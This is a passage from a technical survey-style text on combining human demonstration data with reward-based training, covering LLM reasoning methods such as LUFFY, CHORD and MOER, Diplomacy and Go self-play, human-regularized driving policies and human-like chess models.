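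*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) tested selection on recordings of people who weren't robot experts, including older adults, steering a real arm to open a microwave. The researchers trained a separate policy on each person's recordings, starting from a general-purpose robot model. Keeping only the best-ranked 60% of recordings consistently improved the policies. Because each policy used one person's recordings, selection removed that person's poorer attempts and didn't have to resolve conflicts between operators. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so the size of the improvement for any one person is uncertain.

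In the simulated tests, as the researchers removed more recordings, the new ranking also left a better set than CUPID's did, with quality labels as the standard. But CUPID is designed to improve the policy, which is not quite the same goal as removing recordings with poor labels.

### The same trade-off in language models

When a language model solves a maths problem, the situation is the question plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). Researchers can check the final answer automatically and use the result as the reward. The demonstrations in the following studies are solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, so the studies show how to balance imitation with reward but not what human data contributes.

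*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that adds one demonstration, a solution by DeepSeek-R1, to seven solutions the model writes for each problem. A correct solution earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the average of the eight. If only the demonstration is correct, the average is 1/8, so its advantage is 0.875 and that of each of the model's attempts is −0.125. If six of the model's attempts are also correct, the demonstration's advantage is only 0.125, the same as theirs. If all seven are correct, it is zero. The demonstration therefore loses influence on each problem as the model learns to solve it, without a schedule.

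CHORD, from Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, uses an explicit schedule. Its loss is

(1 − μ) · L_reward + μ · L_imitation

where μ falls from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 training steps and then stays there. When the researchers held μ constant, the model did worse, and in some cases no better than with reward alone.

A second version of CHORD keeps μ fixed but weights each demonstration token by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model already gives that token. LUFFY also weights tokens, by passing p through the function f(p) = p/(p + 0.1). We can compare the two by how strongly each pushes the model to make a token more likely, relative to plain imitation. For LUFFY, this is 0.1p/(p + 0.1)², before multiplying by the advantage.

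| Model's probability for the demonstrated token | Plain imitation | LUFFY | CHORD with token weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Both methods give little weight to tokens the model already rates as likely, but LUFFY gives much more weight than CHORD to tokens the model rates as unlikely. Yan and colleagues want LUFFY to teach the model unfamiliar steps, while Zhang and colleagues want CHORD to avoid disrupting what the model already does well. Neither method's weighting depends on whether a token is right, so both rely on the demonstrations being correct. Yan and colleagues removed solutions with wrong final answers before training with LUFFY.

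The schedule and the token weights had similar effects on accuracy but different effects on style. Zhang and colleagues trained a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on three sets of competition problems.

| Method | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average length of a solution, in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 43.8% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 659 |
| Reward alone | 52.1% | 13.2% | 8.5% | 1,423 |
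| Imitation, then reward | 58.4% | 17.1% | 16.3% | 4,830 |
| CHORD with falling μ | 60.8% | 18.1% | 17.9% | 6,081 |
| CHORD with token weights | 62.5% | 18.2% | 17.2% | 2,444 |

DeepSeek-R1's solutions averaged 6,132 tokens. The model trained with the falling schedule ended up writing solutions almost as long, even though imitation made up only 5% of the loss by then. The token-weighted version was as accurate with solutions less than half as long. It also scored 56.2% on a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 43.3% for the schedule and 45.8% for reward alone. Weighting tokens apparently let the model learn the useful reasoning without copying much of DeepSeek-R1's style.

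Later checks cast doubt on how much these methods gain over imitating first and using reward afterwards. Yan and colleagues had reported that LUFFY beat earlier reward-based methods by an average of more than 6 percentage points across six sets of maths problems. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in widely used training software that had weakened the imitation stage in many comparisons. The more serious bug discarded most of the gradient in each update, because only the first part of each batch reached the optimiser. With both bugs fixed, imitation followed by reward averaged 57.0%. LUFFY's published average was 50.1%, and it scored 46.3% when Limozin and colleagues reran it, but they didn't test CHORD.

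Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on the same data and base model in *MOER*. Training on reward alone averaged 45.5%, CHORD 45.2%, imitation followed by reward 48.2% and LUFFY 48.4%. Adding a plain imitation loss to the reward throughout training averaged only 40.1%, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a constant weight works badly.

The paper's own method, MOER, scored 49.1%. It gives the model the beginning of DeepSeek-R1's solution and lets it write the rest. Over the course of training, the part it provides shrinks from all of the reasoning to a tenth of it. If the model's ending is wrong, MOER replaces the whole attempt with the original solution. Without this replacement, training collapsed, and even the best version saved during training averaged only 46.2%. Shortening the provided part mattered much less, since a version that always used complete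 solutions scored 48.6%.

The ranking may still depend on how well each team trained the baseline. LUFFY scored about the same in both reruns, but the baseline, imitation followed by reward, scored almost 9 points lower for Zhong and colleagues than for Limozin and colleagues. Most of that gap was already there after the imitation stage, when the averages were 44.1% and 52.2%.

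## What does human data buy when acting like a person is the aim?

Suppose two cars meet head-on on a narrow road, and each driver must steer to their own left or right. If both choose the same side, they pass and earn 1 point each. Otherwise they crash and earn nothing. A policy trained by self-play, meaning against copies of itself, will settle on whichever side happens to be more common early in training. Either side earns full reward when the copies agree, so the reward doesn't indicate which side people use. If people keep right 99% of the time, a policy that has settled on the left will pass its copies but crash into 99 out of 100 human drivers.

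More self-play doesn't teach the copies to keep right, as people do. Once 95% of them keep left, a copy that switched to the right would get past only 5% of the others, so it would earn less reward.

Human data can settle which side the copies keep to if the designer uses it early. While the copies still choose sides at random, left and right are each worth 0.5, so only a penalty for departing from a cloned human policy separates them. In principle, even a tiny penalty weight λ then makes the policy keep right 99% of the time, like the clone. From then on, the reward favours the right as well. The same penalty can fail if the designer adds it late. When 95% of the copies already keep left, left is worth 0.9 more than right, and at λ = 0.1 the policy still keeps left about 99% of the time.

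Human mistakes can be worth modelling too. A self-driving car needs to predict that some drivers will pull out without looking, although it shouldn't do so itself. A chess program that beginners practise against should make beginners' mistakes, to prepare them for opponents who make the same mistakes.

### Playing against a single opponent

Conventions matter much less in a game like Go, where two players have directly opposed interests. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that sound self-play methods for such games converge to a strategy that, in a balanced game, doesn't lose on average against any opponent. A policy trained this way can therefore beat people without data on how they play.

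In the best-known example, a network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, even though AlphaGo Zero soon outplayed it. The human-trained network was also better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, perhaps because AlphaGo Zero's forecasts assumed that both sides would go on playing as it would.

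The self-taught player rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, then shifted to variations that were previously unknown. It learned to handle ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only much later in training. Its network's first choice matched the professional's move in at most about half of positions.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero later beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used much the same algorithm but was also trained on human games and used hand-designed input features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. It does show that a program trained without human games could outplay one trained with them.

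### Playing among people

Seven-player Diplomacy combines competition with cooperation. An attack often needs the support of another player's unit, and the support counts only if the two orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to guess which of several equally good plans the others have in mind.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA for this game by self-play, with no human data. In a two-player variant, DORA beat top human players, averaging 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, the researchers placed one program among six copies of another, so an equally strong program would score 14.3% on average.

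| One player | Among six copies of | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DORA | SearchBot, which plans using networks trained on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| A self-play program that started from human data | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| A self-play program that started from human data | DORA | 3.2% |

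Copies of DORA easily beat an outsider, but DORA did worse than average among programs that play more like people. It did even worse among copies of a program trained the same way, with only the random seed changed. The two training runs had evidently settled on different conventions, as two policies in the narrow-road example might. The program that started from human data did very well among SearchBots and badly among DORAs, so its strength also depended on which programs it played against.

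Starting from human data doesn't always keep a policy close to human play. It would on the narrow road, where the first copies would already keep right. But Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) found that in Diplomacy, a policy initialised from a clone of human play drifted away from human moves as self-play continued. Throughout training, they penalised their program, Diplodocus, for departing from the clone.

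Diplodocus also separates predicting people from imitating them. When it simulates a turn, it gives each player a penalty weight drawn at random from between 0.0001 and 0.1, so that some players stay close to human habits and others mostly pursue reward. It then chooses its own move with a weight of 0.0001, which gives nearly the most rewarding response to the fairly human behaviour it predicts from the others. On the first turn, it uses larger weights to get more varied and human-like openings.

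Four programs played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who didn't know which player was the program.

| Program | Training | Average score over 50 games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull toward the clone | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull for some simulated players | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | Practice against copies of the human clone | 23% ± 4% |
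| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% |

The margins are one standard error, so DORA's deficit is fairly clear but the gap between Diplodocus and BRBot is not. The best-rated human scored 25% ± 6% over 13 games, so the tournament doesn't establish that Diplodocus beats the best people either. The contractor who ran it ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. Three expert players judged the programs' moves without knowing which program made them. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

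BRBot illustrates a risk in modelling human mistakes. It learned the best response to a clone of human play, which makes some serious blunders that real people seldom make. A policy that relies on those blunders will do worse against people than against the clone. The simulated players in Diplodocus choose moves based on reward as well as human habit, so they blunder less. In games among programs, where the measurements were more precise, BRBot scored 18% and the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%.

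### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving has conventions too, and Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data a policy needs to learn them. Their simulator starts each scene from a nine-second recording of real traffic collected by the company Waymo. Every car, cyclist and pedestrian starts at its first recorded position, and its destination is its last recorded position. The policy controls all of them during training. Each earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward has no terms for following distance, lanes or giving way.

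The researchers trained a clone on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours or 30 hours of recordings of an expert driving Waymo's own car. They then froze the clone and trained a new policy from scratch, penalizing it for departing from the clone's action probabilities in the situations the new policy reached. They used the human data only to train the clone and put no human transitions in a replay buffer. The penalty weight stayed at λ = 0.075, and the amount of recorded driving affected only the clone's quality. Each policy practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

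In the main test, the policy controlled one car in each of 10,000 new scenes while all other road users followed their recorded paths. A collision counted as the car's fault if the other road user was in front of the car and the car was moving toward them. The researchers compared their policies with SMART, an imitation model trained to predict recorded traffic.

| Training | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road | Reached destination cleanly |
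| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with clone | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with clone | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with clone | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with clone | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
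| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of an imitation model with 2,500 times as much data. The clone trained to imitate those 30 minutes drove poorly on its own, reaching its destination cleanly in only 37% of scenes, about as often as SMART did. The skill came from self-play, but the clone was good enough to indicate which kind of skilled driving people use.

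The remaining collisions were also milder. The share of at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. Cars trained with the clone kept longer distances, gave way at junctions and cut in less. Their trips took 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.8 for cars trained by self-play alone.

The car hurries because each step of delay multiplies the one-point reward for arriving by 0.99, so arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.68 and arriving after 64 is worth 0.53. Human drivers want to arrive on time but don't try to save every second. With the clone, the car's average distance from the human driver's position along the route fell from 13.3 metres to 5.6, and its distance to the side of the human's path fell from 2.4 metres to 1.3.

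### What the human data cost

Thirty minutes of human driving data barely changed how often the car reached its destination cleanly. The car had fewer collisions, but it left the road in 1.4% of scenes instead of 0.6%. Some of this increase may be faithful imitation, since people may sometimes drive across what the map marks as the road's edge, and a policy that imitates them would do the same. When the researchers replayed the human driver's recorded movements in the simulator, rounded to the actions available to the policy, the car left the road in 1.2% of scenes.

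The policy trained with ten minutes of human data did worse overall than one trained without any. Clean arrivals fell from 96.7% to 94.1%, and collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9%. Fewer collisions were the policy's fault, but those that weren't rose from about 0.6% to 2.5%, by subtraction.

Replayed traffic doesn't react, which probably explains part of that rise. A recorded car follows its path whatever happens in front of it, so it will hit a car that waits where the original driver didn't, while a real driver would usually brake. Counting only at-fault collisions removes this problem but creates another, because a stationary car is never at fault under that definition. With 30 minutes of data, the policies covered 99.8% of their routes on average, so they weren't just standing still, but slower driving alone could account for some of the improvement.

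Cornelisse and colleagues also ran the policies in the 200 test scenes where the car's path crossed the most other paths. They varied the number of recorded scenes the policy practised in, which changes the variety of roads and starting positions without adding to the clone's data. The at-fault collision rates follow.

| Practice scenes | Other traffic | No human driving | 30 minutes | 3 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
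| 10 | Replayed | 46.2% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| 100 | Replayed | 29.9% | 18.0% | 24.0% |
| 1,000 | Replayed | 7.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | Replayed | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | Replayed | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 50,000 | Reactive | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |

With few practice scenes, policies trained with three hours of human driving did worse than those trained with thirty minutes, though still better than those trained with none. The researchers don't explain why. The margins of error, about one percentage point in the first two rows, cover only repeated drives by the same trained policies, so retraining could change the order.

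Variety of scenes mattered far more than the amount of human driving. The "thirty minutes" figure leaves out some human information, because the policy also practised on starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded drives, although it never saw how people drove between them. The self-play policy without a clone used the same ones, so the comparison between the two policies is still fair.

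In the last row, the other cars follow a simple rule that keeps them in the centre of their lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. Human data helped less there. Thirty minutes lowered at-fault collisions by one percentage point, with a margin of 0.4 on each figure, and three hours made almost no difference. Clean arrivals stayed at about 89% with either amount. Thirty hours of driving did better, with 2.2% at-fault collisions and 90.8% clean arrivals. Because these cars react but don't drive like people, they test whether the policy copes with responsive traffic more than whether it fits in with human drivers.

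Policies that practised among replayed traffic had at-fault collisions in only 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with such traffic, a lower rate than any policy trained with a clone. When every car used the same policy, their rate rose to 0.8% to 1.2%. A policy can therefore do very well in the replay test without being good at driving among cars that respond to it. Nobody has yet tested the policies with human drivers, on a road or in a simulator.

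### Predicting chess players and their mistakes

Chess offers a more direct test of human-likeness, move-match accuracy, which is how often a model picks the move the human played. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3 by imitation alone on fast games from Lichess. The model sees the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. It matched the human move in 57.1% of 884,049 test positions. The original Maia scored 51.6%, and the previous best model, which had more than four times as many parameters as Maia-3 and also searched ahead, scored 55.9%.

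The earlier positions help because people follow plans. In a small version of the model, adding them raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%, mostly for weaker players. Going back 31 positions instead of seven brought no further gain.

Most Lichess games are between players of ordinary strength, so a random sample would contain little very weak or very strong play. Monroe and colleagues divided the games into 22 groups by the players' average rating and took up to ten games per group from each batch of 20,000. If one group had 2,000 games in the batch and another had 20, a game from the smaller group would be 100 times as likely to be chosen. This oversampling of rarer skill levels is meant to make every level count equally in training. The researchers don't compare it with training on the natural mix of games, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The 57.1% figure doesn't weight skill levels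 equally, since the test set has few positions from the extremes.

Maia-3's accuracy at predicting moves improved most for strong players, by up to five percentage points over earlier models without search. For weak and intermediate players, accuracy levelled off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that these players' moves are simple but inconsistent. If half the players in a position choose the most popular move, a model that predicts a single move can be right at most half the time.

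Move-match accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model reproduces mistakes. Suppose half the players find the good move in a position and the rest split evenly among five blunders, so each blunder has a 10% share. We can compare a model that always plays the most popular move with one that picks each move as often as people do.

| Model | Blunders | Matches a given player's move |
| --- | --- | --- |
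| People | 50% | |
| Always plays the most popular move | 0% | 50% |
| Plays each move as often as people do | 50% | 30% |

The second model reproduces human mistakes perfectly but has much lower move-match accuracy. It matches the good move 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time and the blunders 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5% of the time. A better measure would compare the model's probability for each mistake with how often people make it.

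Monroe and colleagues list making natural mistakes as one use for Maia-3, but they don't report a separate test of whether it does. They do report how much probability the model gives to the moves people played, which depends on more than its first choice but combines good and bad moves in a single figure. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* trained a separate network to predict whether a person was about to make a large mistake, and it clearly outperformed the baselines. However, a practice partner would also need to predict which mistake the person would make.

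*Chessformer* also describes a very strong chess engine with the same network design as Maia-3, and concludes that human compatibility and strength need not be opposing goals. That holds for the design, but Maia-3 was trained on people's games and the strong engine is a separate model trained on an engine's games against itself. Neither is evidence that a single policy can be both human-compatible and very strong.

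### Where strength and human-likeness part ways

A single policy can become both stronger and more human-like when it lacks a skill that people have. Strong chess players look ahead, but a policy cloned from their moves does not. The Maia model for players rated around 1900 plays hundreds of rating points below them. Jacob and colleagues added a short search to several clones, which examines possible continuations and favors moves that lead to good results. A high setting of the parameter c keeps the search close to the clone, while a low setting lets estimated value dominate. The table gives the share of human moves that each version predicted.

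| Players | Clone alone | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Adding a little search made every clone better at predicting human moves, and much stronger as well. Some settings won over 90% of games against the clone alone while predicting people better than it did. As the weight on value increased further, prediction got worse again, and this happened sooner for the weakest players. Search corrects errors that an 1100-rated player makes, so it soon produces a better player than the one it is meant to imitate. Even without search, the weakest Maia models seem to outplay the people they learned from when moves are sampled at a low temperature,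 as the models in *Transcendence* did.

A policy can also become both stronger and more human-like when success depends on what other people expect. In Diplomacy, a weak bias toward human play improved both the score and the prediction of human moves. Go requires no coordination, so playing like people offered AlphaGo Zero no such advantage.

The two goals conflict where a human habit reduces reward. Waiting at a junction delays the car's arrival, so a policy rewarded for speed will learn to push through unless something prevents it. Self-play alone scored 0.680 on a standard measure of how closely simulated driving resembles recorded traffic, and adding thirty minutes of human driving raised the score to 0.725. More human data didn't raise it further. SMART scored highest, at 0.755, but it had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the policy with thirty minutes of data and reached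 its destination cleanly far less often. SMART would therefore be the better choice for simulating realistic traffic, but the self-play policy with thirty minutes of data would be the better choice for driving a car through that traffic.
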